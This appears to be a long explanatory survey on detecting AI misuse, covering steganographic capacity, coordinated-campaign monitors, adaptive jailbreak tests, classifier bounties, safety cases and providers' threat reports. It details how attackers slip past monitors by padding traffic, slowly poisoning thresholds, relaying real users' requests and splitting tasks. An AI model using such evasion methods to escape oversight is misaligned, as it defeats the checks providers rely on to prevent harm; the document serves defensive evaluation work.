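In the cryptographic version of the problem, the warden knows the hiding method and the distribution of innocent letters, and may even choose the secret message, but doesn't know the key. *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, proves that secure hiding is possible if one-way functions exist and the sender can draw samples of innocent letters, and that both conditions are necessary. In its construction, the sender draws innocent letters until one happens to encode the next piece of the secret under the key. The need for samples is the more interesting condition for a model provider,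 because an attacker who wants to blend in perfectly needs a large supply of realistic requests, which it might get from public chat logs or its own customers.

If a sender imitates ordinary letters or images perfectly, the amount they can hide grows in proportion to the number they send. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that imperfect imitation is worth studying because neither side has perfect knowledge of something as complex as digital photographs. Andrew Ker showed in 2007 that with imperfect imitation, the amount a sender can hide across many images grows only with the square root of their number. In experiments reported in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, real hiding methods followed this limit closely.

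The law has exceptions. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends treating it with caution, because some models of hiding allow the secret message to grow in proportion to the traffic. The disagreement is largely about which hiding methods are realistic. A sender can also escape the limit by learning. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) explains that longer messages give the warden more evidence but also give the sender more examples to learn from, so the imitation can improve quickly enough to offset the extra evidence. An attacker with access to a growing collection of real chats may be able to do the same.

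A sender can also hide more by exploiting the warden's blind spots. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) simulates a sender who puts most of the message into images to which a detector barely reacts. When the warden used the same detector, the amount the sender could hide grew at best roughly as *n*^0.85, where *n* is the number of images. With a hundred times as many images, the sender could hide about 50 times as much, compared with ten times under the square-root law. The growth was slower when the warden used a different detector, even a worse one. This is another reason for a provider to hide which monitor it is running.

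### Harmless groups that look like campaigns

The ideal test in the table is given the accounts to watch, but a real monitor has to find them among ordinary users, who also act in groups. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework problem before a deadline, and a company's scripts may send nearly identical prompts from several accounts. A monitor that looks for coordination will therefore find harmless cases every week. It can catch a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive harmless group, a requirement Khilar calls the "benign-coordination barrier".

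Suppose harmless groups sometimes behave exactly as the campaign does, so that the joint distribution of their requests is the same. If such a group appears in a fraction π of weeks, independently of the other traffic, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of α catches the campaign with probability at most

α/π.

Suppose the monitor may raise a false alarm in at most α = 1% of weeks without a campaign, and π = 20% of those weeks contain a lookalike group. In 100 such weeks, about 20 contain a lookalike group, and the monitor may raise only one false alarm. Even if that alarm always falls in a week with a lookalike group, the monitor reacts to only one such group in 20. Since it can't distinguish the campaign from these groups, it catches the campaign at most 5% of the time.

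A better classifier can't help here, as in Sun and colleagues' example of the three strangers. The provider needs other evidence that distinguishes the campaign from ordinary use, such as payment details. If groups of ordinary users who look like the campaign appear in fewer than 1% of weeks, the bound doesn't limit a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate.

Attackers who resell access to a model could match ordinary use almost perfectly by forwarding their own customers' requests. Khilar calls these relays the hard case but did not simulate any. A relay might still be detectable, for example if it mixes several people's conversations in one account or forwards only the most valuable requests.

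Harmless groups that don't match the campaign exactly can also hide it if there are enough of them. Suppose the groups' scores are independent and there are ν harmless groups a week on average. To keep the weekly false-alarm rate at α, the provider must set the threshold so that only about α/ν of them exceed it. With α = 1%, a campaign is flagged only if it scores higher than 99% of harmless groups when there is one a week, and 99.99% when there are a hundred.

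Real traffic didn't fit this simple model. The threshold for Khilar's first monitor stayed roughly flat as the population grew, so the formula is only a qualitative guide. But in a separate simulation with 100 accounts, a single tight cluster of harmless users made one set of tests go from catching every campaign to catching none.

### Fifty accounts among real users

To see how a monitor would perform with real harmless groups, Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and treated each internet address as an account. Khilar developed the monitors on about a year of data, then froze the design and tested it once on 17 later weeks. In each test, 50 attacking accounts replaced ordinary ones, and each sent about 33 requests a week.

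The monitor works in four steps:

1. It turns each account's requests into a list of numbers that represents their topics, and measures how this differs from the previous four weeks of traffic.
2. It looks for a group of accounts that differ from ordinary traffic in similar ways.
3. It scores how strongly the group's requests concentrate on a broad topic, compared with how often they nearly repeat one another.
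4. It raises the alarm if the score is higher than about 99% of scores from past weeks.

The first version gives more weight to accounts that differ more from ordinary traffic, so an attacker can reduce each account's weight by padding it with ordinary questions. A second version, which Khilar calls "hollowed selection", compares only the direction of each account's difference and ignores its size. Fifty accounts that each spend half their time on mathematics still differ from ordinary traffic in the same direction.

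| Traffic in the 17 later weeks | First version raises the alarm | Hollowed version raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Questions from a maths dataset | 86% | 100% |
| The same, half replaced by ordinary questions | 0% | 57% |
| Least detectable campaign | 0% | 4% |
| Harmless customer testing a model from ten accounts | 87% | 100% |

Monitors that judged each account separately caught at most 1% of the dataset campaigns in the development data. For padded campaigns, the hollowed version's detection rate ranged from 50% to 96%, depending on the sample, the method of representing topics and the accounts included.

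The last row shows a serious drawback. The harmless customer was running a standard set of maths questions, as companies do when they compare models. The monitor detects groups of accounts with an unusual shared interest, so a person would have to work out what each group was doing.

In the least detectable campaign, every request was a real user's question, and half of them were about maths. By the earlier formula, an ideal test would need about three requests to detect it. The hollowed version received about 1,640 a week and hardly ever raised the alarm. Much of this gap arises because the ideal test is told in advance which accounts to watch and what the attacker wants.

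The hollowed version gave the campaign a higher score than a week without a campaign 97% of the time, but the score was usually too low to cross the threshold. Adding up several weeks of scores might therefore catch the campaign, but Khilar did not test this. Some of the signal may be an artifact of how Khilar built the attacking accounts, which mixed requests from many people. Accounts filled with random ordinary requests also scored unusually high.

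### What covert campaigns lose

Escaping detection is of little use to an attacker who learns little, so Khilar trained a small model on the questions and answers each campaign would have collected, and tested it on school maths problems. The model solved 3.5% of them before training. After 3,000 requests, the dataset campaign had raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points and the padded campaign by 7.6. The least detectable campaign raised it by only 2.2, which is 79% less than the dataset campaign.

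Khilar also had a language model rewrite useful questions in the style of real users, but a classifier could still tell most of the rewrites from real questions, and only 7.9% passed. A campaign built to match real users as closely as possible evaded all the monitors and raised the score by 4.4 points, or 42% of the dataset campaign's gain. Because so few rewrites were convincing, this campaign was equivalent to only 151 distinct questions.

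These losses may not carry over to other attackers. They come from one small student model trained twice, and the covert campaigns' gains were 4 to 18 problems out of 400. The rewriting model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger one could probably imitate users much better. A student that already had some mathematical skill gained 9.8 points from just 100 questions, and padding did not measurably reduce that gain. Such an attacker could finish before any weekly monitor had collected much data.

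For slower campaigns, the relevant measure is how much the attacker has gained by the first alarm. The first version of the monitor typically caught the dataset campaign in its first week, when the small model had gained 8.8 points. But with a 1% false-alarm rate per week, about a quarter of the 16-week periods without a campaign contained a false alarm. A stricter rule kept the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, but it limits how much evidence one week can contribute, so even this obvious campaign took three weeks to catch. By then the model had gained 12.7 points. In most runs, the first version did not catch the padded campaign within 16 weeks under either rule.

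### Teaching the monitor to expect an attack

A monitor that learns what is normal from recent traffic can also learn from the attacker's traffic. Khilar simulated a campaign that grew gradually over the eight weeks the provider was using to set its thresholds. Once the campaign reached full size, the hollowed version caught it 32% of the time, compared with 98% when the same campaign began suddenly. The first version caught the sudden campaign 80% of the time and the gradual one 2% of the time.

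A long history gives little protection. If the threshold is the score that only 1% of past weeks exceeded, the campaign's own scores can set it once more than 1% of those weeks contain the campaign, such as two weeks in a hundred. In the development data, comparing new traffic with an old, fixed sample raised the first version's detection rate from 12% to 44%, but it also raised the false alarm rate to 5.2%. Ordinary use changes over time, so an old sample describes it less and less accurately.

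### A few accounts in a crowd

Attackers made up 14% to 50% of the monitored accounts in the main experiment. Fifty attackers among 100,000 accounts would make up 0.05%. In larger populations, where attackers made up 2.5% or less of accounts, Khilar found no monitor that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms near 1%.

The first difficulty is finding the right accounts. As the attackers' share fell from 20% to 0.5%, the detection rate of the monitor's first version fell from 100% to zero, because it selected other groups instead. When Khilar gave it the correct group to score, that group still exceeded the threshold every time.

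A third version scores up to 20 groups instead of one. It found at least 93% of unpadded campaigns among as many as 10,000 accounts, but only with thresholds chosen using the test data, which a provider couldn't do. With realistic thresholds, its false-alarm rate was at least 5%. Khilar assembled these large populations from different weeks, which probably removed many of the harmless groups that form around the same event, so campaigns could be even harder to detect in real traffic.

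Monitoring works much better when the provider already knows some of a campaign's accounts. Given 30% of them, Khilar's method recovered at least 96% of the campaign's total in populations of up to 10,000, again under favourable conditions that included knowing the campaign's size. A provider could find the initial accounts through shared payment details or identity checks.

The provider could also create new evidence by slowing down a suspicious group in randomly chosen weeks and watching whether other accounts take over the work. Because the weeks are random, the attacker can't contaminate the comparison in advance. In Khilar's simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to accounts the monitor hadn't flagged. But it also raised a false alarm in 82% to 98% of runs with a harmless team that shared a queue of work. The test took twelve weeks, during which the provider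 would be giving some honest customers worse service.

### Choosing how much to risk

*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the attacker's choice of how closely to imitate ordinary use as a game. An agent is supposed to use a known model but may secretly use a modified one. Each response earns the agent a reward, and a monitor tests whether the responses still come from the original model. The game ends when the test raises an alarm. The agent wants the largest total reward before then, and the monitor wants to stop a modified model as soon as possible while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below α.

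If the modified model earns *r* per response on average and has relative entropy *D* with respect to the original, the agent's expected total is about

*r* × ln(1/α)/*D*.

The agent can't change α, so it maximises *r*/*D*, the reward per unit of evidence. In the Nash equilibrium, it gives each response a probability proportional to

original probability × *e*^(reward/β),

where β is the highest achievable value of *r*/*D*. The monitor's best response is Wald's test, comparing the original model with this modified one. These results are approximations that become accurate as α approaches zero.

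The same calculation gives an attacking customer's best compromise in the maths example. Suppose a useful answer is worth 1 and every request costs 0.02. Ordinary traffic loses money, because it is worth only 0.0148 per request. If 5% of the attacker's requests are useful, the campaign gains about 5 net before the alarm. If 2% are useful, it breaks even, however long it lasts. The best share is about 2.6%, which lets the campaign run for about 1,300 requests and gain about 8 net.

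If requests cost less than 0.0148, the attacker would do best to imitate ordinary traffic exactly and carry on forever. Harris and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that an agent using the original model loses on average. A provider can't assume the same about its customers, but it can make exact imitation less profitable by charging more per request.

Harris and colleagues tested the game on a hosting company that charges by the length of a response and so has a reason to make its models write longer ones. The company and an auditor calculated the equilibrium model separately. With the small model Llama-3.2-1B, the auditor needed an average of between 4.4 and 6.6 responses to detect the change, depending on the reward setting. An auditor with the company's exact modified model would have needed between 1.8 and 2.5. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the change was so obvious that about one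 response was enough. The auditor's false-alarm rate was between 0% and 6%, against a target of 5%.

An auditor running these tests needs far less evidence than a provider would, partly because the auditor has a copy of the original model and can calculate how likely it was to produce any response. A provider can't calculate how likely its customers' requests are, so it has to estimate ordinary behaviour from past traffic, which changes over time and may contain earlier attacks. The auditor also knows what the company wants and watches a single stream of responses, so it doesn't have to find a few attackers among many customers.

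Detection ends the game for the agent, but an attacker with cheap accounts can start again. In the maths example, starting again would be worthwhile whenever replacing the lost accounts cost less than about 8. The monitor's objective in the game also depends only on how long detection takes, not on how much harm a particular response does. Waiting for evidence to build up makes sense against an attacker who needs thousands of answers, but it can't stop one who needs a single answer.

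## How is a monitor tested against an attacker who adapts?

In most of the experiments on campaigns, the researchers fixed the attacker's plan before the monitor ran. A real attacker would notice what failed and try something else. Security researchers use the term "adaptive attack" for an attack designed against the particular defence under test.

In terms of the earlier monitoring experiment, a test against adaptive attackers tries to find the smallest ε at which a monitor is secure against a given class of attackers. For a fixed monitor M with a false-positive rate of at most α, that number is

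*V*(M) = the highest value of Pr[A wins against M] for any attacker A in the class.

The test measures what an attacker achieves by playing its best response to the monitor, M. The attacker's class specifies what it knows, how many requests and accounts it can use, and how long it can work.

These limits can affect *V*(M) as much as the monitor does. Suppose the best available attack gets past a monitor once in a thousand tries. An attacker with 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and an attacker with 10,000 is almost certain to succeed. If each failure closes an account and the attacker has only five accounts, the chance is 0.5%.

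### What a failed attack proves

Nobody can calculate *V*(M) for a real monitor, because the class includes attacks nobody has thought of. Providers instead use a red team, a group of people who attack a system so its owner can fix the weaknesses they find. If the red team succeeds 5% of the time, *V*(M) is at least about 5%, but a better attacker might succeed far more often. Red-teaming therefore gives a lower bound on the attacker's best result, while a provider deciding whether to release a model needs an upper bound.

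When every attack fails, statistics can help only a little. If an attack fails in all of *n* independent trials, its true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 300 failures put it below about 1%. But this bound applies only to the attack the testers tried. In the earlier example, the monitor always catches nineteen styles of request and always misses the twentieth, so a red team that tried only the first nineteen could fail 300 times and learn nothing about the one that works.

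Red teams that keep inventing new attacks learn more, but real attackers can outnumber them. Suppose one new attack in a million defeats the monitor. A red team that tries 200,000 attacks has an 18% chance of finding one that works. If users try ten million after launch, they will almost certainly find one.

### A benchmark with fixed attacks

A static benchmark, which is a fixed collection of harmful and harmless conversations, is cheaper than a red team, and researchers can use it to score any number of monitors. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues contains about 6,200 conversations between users and AI agents. Some show decomposition attacks, and others show prompt injection, in which an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. The open-weight model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and made up the results of the agent's actions.

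Pramod and colleagues scored 17 monitor configurations with false positives capped at 10%. They counted a first flag as timely if it came after the agent's first harmful commitment but before the attack was complete. The table shows results for four monitors that used Gemma 4, as percentages of harmful conversations.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: flagged | Decomposition: timely | Injection: flagged | Injection: timely |
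|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 78.4 | 33.4 | 81.5 | 62.4 |
| Whole conversation, judging the purpose of the tasks | 95.6 | 16.6 | – | – |
| Whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94.3 | 43.3 | 99.7 | 94.9 |
| Suspicious passages that a model first picks out | 93.2 | 49.5 | 99.5 | 90.0 |

The second monitor has no injection results because it could not meet the 10% limit. Even at its strictest setting, it flagged 63% of harmless conversations.

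Most monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of decomposition attacks, but only 14% to 50% at a time that counted. Almost all the other flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues read 21 of these early flags and found that something harmful came before all but one. Whether early flags are a failure depends on what the provider does with them. A human reviewer might find the early notice useful, but a provider that stops the agent automatically would interrupt work that had not yet done any harm.

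The same question arises when an agent refuses a harmful request. Pramod and colleagues found that, with most of the models they tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The benchmark counts these flags as false positives, although a provider looking for attackers might want to know who made the request.

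The timely percentages are also somewhat inflated, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same conversations they scored. When they set the thresholds on separate conversations, the timely share of decomposition attacks fell by an average of about 12 percentage points for the Gemma monitors.

A static benchmark is good at exposing blind spots, such as the second monitor's trouble with injection, and can show whether an update has reopened an old weakness. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and new automated attacks. In OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison favours the newer model if the tests include attacks that testers developed against the older one.

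The attacks in a static benchmark can't adapt to the monitor. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a good score on their benchmark suggests a monitor will catch unintentional abuse, but "does not say anything about the robustness to an intentional adversary".

### Twelve defences, tested again

Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two defences that work by changing the model's prompt, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

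For each defence, Nasr and colleagues followed the original paper's test procedure, sometimes adding tasks, and chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. The attacker used the result of each attempt to improve the next. They considered white-box attackers and two kinds of black-box attacker, only one of which could see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they attempted, while a fixed attack succeeded in none. Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that the successful attacks had not merely fooled the automatic scoring.

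They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power it would take. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a day of computing on a cluster of commercially available chips isn't secure in the cryptographer's sense.

That day's work might still deter some attackers, and it might produce enough suspicious traffic for the provider to ban the rest. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence alone, whereas providers combine several. Their results refute the original claims of near-perfect robustness, but they don't measure how much a defence slows an attacker down. They also can't be used to rank the defences, because the tasks and attacks differed.

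The study also warns against relying only on automated attackers. Simple programs were far better than people at finding attacks on image classifiers, but existing programs for attacking language models are slow and expensive, and skilled people routinely do better. A test that uses only automated attacks, even adaptive ones, is therefore likely to underestimate *V*(M).

### Paying people to break a monitor

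Anthropic has published several tests in which it paid people to attack its monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test of two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers. The researchers trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

In one test, researchers invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field, and offered up to $15,000 for one. To succeed, participants had to get answers to all ten of the test's questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and the answers had to be at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

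No participant succeeded, though Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants had spent 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). One report that first looked like a success was the result of a software error, which let the system continue an answer for up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier on its own would not have revealed this error.

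Human testers spent thousands of hours on the prototype, but the test had no strict cap on false positives, which makes the result less impressive. The prototype refused far more requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues also built a more practical system, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in ordinary traffic. They tested this system with automated evaluations instead, and it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

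*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives both figures for each system tested. An attack counted as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Attacks per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
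| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| A check on the model's activations, then a stronger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The first system has the same basic design as the one that nobody defeated in 2025. This time, participants found four attacks that got answers to every question. By their own account, these took an average of 27 hours. In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the fourth system, participants had one high-risk success, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack got answers to all eight questions. The fourth system needs 3.5% as much computing power as the first.

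The evidence that the fourth system is more robust is encouraging but weak. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and if successes came independently, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The number of attempts is also a poor measure of effort, because testers of the fourth system averaged nearly two a minute, so many attempts were probably small variations on one idea. Sending more variations lowers the success rate per attempt without improving the monitor. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the bounty between some tests.

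The third system shows that a red team can miss a successful attack. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme found one, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

### When has the attacker won?

A successful jailbreak may still make the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect for two attacks on the older design, using difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly. When its prompts and answers were disguised as the attacks required, it scored 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. An evaluation of a monitor that counts every unblocked answer as a win for the attacker would overstate what these attackers gained.

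Disputes about what counts as a win can have large consequences. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and private organisations had attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but that someone probably would eventually. Soon after the launch, an outsider claimed a jailbreak, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

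On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past the safeguards and have the model identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. The researchers got past the classifier, but on this evidence they gained no uplift. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

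Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into an attack
- how easily an attacker could discover or obtain the method

The total score gives a level from 0 to 4, which assessors can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets a 0, whatever its other scores. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. When no other tool could find this flaw, a jailbreak that made a model find it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

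The scale makes the winning condition clearer, but a provider that applies it to its own model benefits from a low score. The result would be more credible if an outside assessor applied the scale, or if the winning condition were fixed before testing started.

A test result can also go out of date quickly. Before restoring access, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms on routine programming. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a modified version. In August, Anthropic adjusted the model's biology safeguards, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the system then handed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. This helps honest users, but tests of the earlier safeguards can't show how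 well the new version resists attack.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, says the company has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest of five levels. Testers may have found less severe ones. The card also says that outside testers' findings contribute to the decision to launch.

### From hours of work to expected harm

Thirty hours of work might deter a prankster but not someone planning a mass poisoning. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a provider could use such figures to estimate harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a hypothetical provider and attackers with little expertise and less than $30,000.

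The provider's experts first write a set of requests that represent the help such an attacker would need. Each member of a red team then tries to get the requests answered. This produces a curve for each member showing how many requests they completed over time.

The estimate counts bans as extra time. Banning the testers would leave them less time to look for weaknesses, so the provider instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded hours. To set the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to get around the provider's identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust this figure for illegal methods that the team can't try.

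Suppose an attacker using an unprotected model gets *Q* useful answers a day, so that *r* answers take *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) additional days, then

*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*),

where *p*(*t*) is the attacker's chance of causing the harm after working for *t* days. In other words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. The expected harm per year is the number of attempts, multiplied by the harm from each success and by the average of *p*(*t*) over the times that attackers are willing to spend. The uplift is the difference between this figure and the expected harm if the model didn't exist.

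Suppose 20 people a year make a serious attempt, and one in ten of those who finish the work succeeds. Each attacker needs 40 answers and can get two a day from an unprotected model. Getting past the monitor takes another 20 days. The provider also bans each attacker four times, and each ban delays them by three days.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Successes per year | Increase due to the model |
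|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 90 | 10% | 0.2 | – |
| Model without safeguards | 20 | 80% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Monitor but no bans | 40 | 45% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Monitor and bans | 52 | 30% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If replacing an account took an hour instead of three days, the bans would achieve almost nothing. If the safeguards added more than 70 days, the attacker would do better without the model, and the increase would be zero.

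The weakest numbers here are the shares of attackers who persist, which in practice would come from surveys of experts. If 60% of attackers, rather than 30%, would work for 52 days, the increase in the last row would be 1.0 instead of 0.4. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than no model.

The red team's results are also only a lower bound on what attackers can do. Clymer and colleagues deal with this by requiring testers who are more skilled on average than the attackers, have at least the same resources and information, and earn large sums for succeeding. This is reasonable for one novice working alone but less so for the whole population of attackers, because a novice can use a method that someone more skilled has published.

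The provider continues testing after launch. Its red team searches the internet for new jailbreaks, and the provider buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. Whenever the estimated harm is about to exceed a set limit, the provider has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

A month may be fast enough, because attackers also need time to use a new jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the harm took three months to exceed the limit. They acknowledge that this reasoning fails if an attacker could do serious harm within days or with only a few requests.

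The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the approach as a way to set thresholds for releasing a model. A provider that wanted to keep the increase in the example below 0.5 successes a year could release the model with its monitor and bans, but not with the monitor alone.

### What an evaluation should report

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps. A provider states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it is considering, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retesting, and decides whether all this is enough. The institute wants outsiders either to gather the evidence or to assess it.

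For an outsider to interpret a test of a misuse monitor, the report needs to include:

- **The attackers' knowledge.** This means each relevant item from the earlier list, including what the testers saw after each attempt.
- **Their limits.** The report should give the number of requests and accounts, the time, the money and the computing power available, and whether a flag led to a ban, a time penalty or nothing.
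- **Who they were.** Fifty experts paid for results are a harder test than fifty volunteers, and people who have attacked similar monitors before are harder still.
- **The winning condition.** The provider should fix the tasks, the required quality of the answers and the judge before testing starts. It should also report what the testers could have achieved with a weaker model.
- **The false-positive rate.** It has to come from the same monitor at the same threshold, and the report should describe the harmless traffic. A rate measured on everyday chats may be far too low for biologists or security engineers.
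- **All the results.** These include failed attempts, hours worked and the number of distinct methods tried, as well as successes. If late flags counted as catches, the report should say how late they were.
- **The version.** If the provider fixed weaknesses during the test, the report should separate the results before and after each fix, and list any changes made since.

Some of these details would help attackers. The institute suggests sharing the full justification with relevant third parties and publishing a possibly redacted version. The winning condition, the false-positive rate and the number of attempts could usually stay in the public version, since they reveal little about how to get past the monitor.

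## How well do these games describe real attackers and providers?

Red teams work for the provider and follow its rules, while real attackers have their own aims and habits. Much of what outsiders know about real attackers comes from the threat reports that AI companies publish after banning them.

### Campaigns that providers caught

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, a handful of which succeeded. The group's software split each break-in into technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing defences.

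The group evidently knew what Claude would refuse and which cover story would help. It either didn't know or didn't care that sustained activity might look suspicious. At its peak the operation made several requests per second, and it was eventually detected because it kept going. An attacker who knew the whole monitoring system would probably have slowed down. The group also gained less than its unblocked requests suggest, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

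Campaigns to copy a model leave different traces. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of them had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had also got around OpenAI's access restrictions.

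The three companies knew that Anthropic doesn't serve China, so they used proxy services that resell access through large pools of accounts. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. But DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic, and metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Khilar's monitors, which did badly against padded campaigns, had no such evidence.

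These attackers also adapted quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A monitor that produces one score a week might not have noticed the change for days.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further copying campaigns up to August 2026. Its figures roughly show how busy the accounts were.

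| Company | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3,500 | 3 million | 1 day | 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 771,000 | 10 days | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 400,000 | 20 days | 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | 300,000 | 10 days | 6 |

Khilar's simulated accounts sent just under five requests a day. Alibaba's accounts sent far more, but Moonshot's did not. Moonshot was forwarding questions from its own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model. These requests are hard to tell from ordinary use because real people wrote them. Anthropic looks for proxy networks through metadata and irregular account activity, so it doesn't have to rely on the wording of requests.

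Some attackers ran their own experiments. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different method to try to extract its hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful methods in a larger campaign. It could identify them from Claude's responses alone, without inside knowledge of the safeguards.

In another case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days. The operator later added a software test that failed if certain biology prompts reached Claude instead of a more permissive model.

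OpenAI has also found large operations by following small clues. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a fake think tank. In most of the games, a flag ends the contest or closes an account, but in these cases it started an investigation, which can be much more useful to the provider than blocking one request.

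### The campaigns nobody caught

Threat reports mostly describe attackers who made mistakes, because they are the easiest to catch. Suppose there are 100 campaigns, 60 of them careless and 40 careful. If a provider catches 80% of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones, it catches 48 careless campaigns and 2 careful ones. Judging only by the campaigns it caught, the provider could conclude that 96% of all campaigns are careless, but 38 of the 50 it missed are careful.

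Published reports are also selective. Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable or novel, and says they aren't typical misuse. Its espionage report covers only what the attackers did with Claude.

A provider can estimate how many campaigns it has missed if it has two independent ways of finding them. Suppose it finds 40 campaigns through account metadata and 30 through tips from other companies, with 20 on both lists. The tips include half of the campaigns found through metadata, so they probably include half of all campaigns, which makes 60 in total. The provider knows of 50 and has missed about 10. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if some attackers are good at avoiding both methods, as careful ones would be.

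### Attackers who make mistakes

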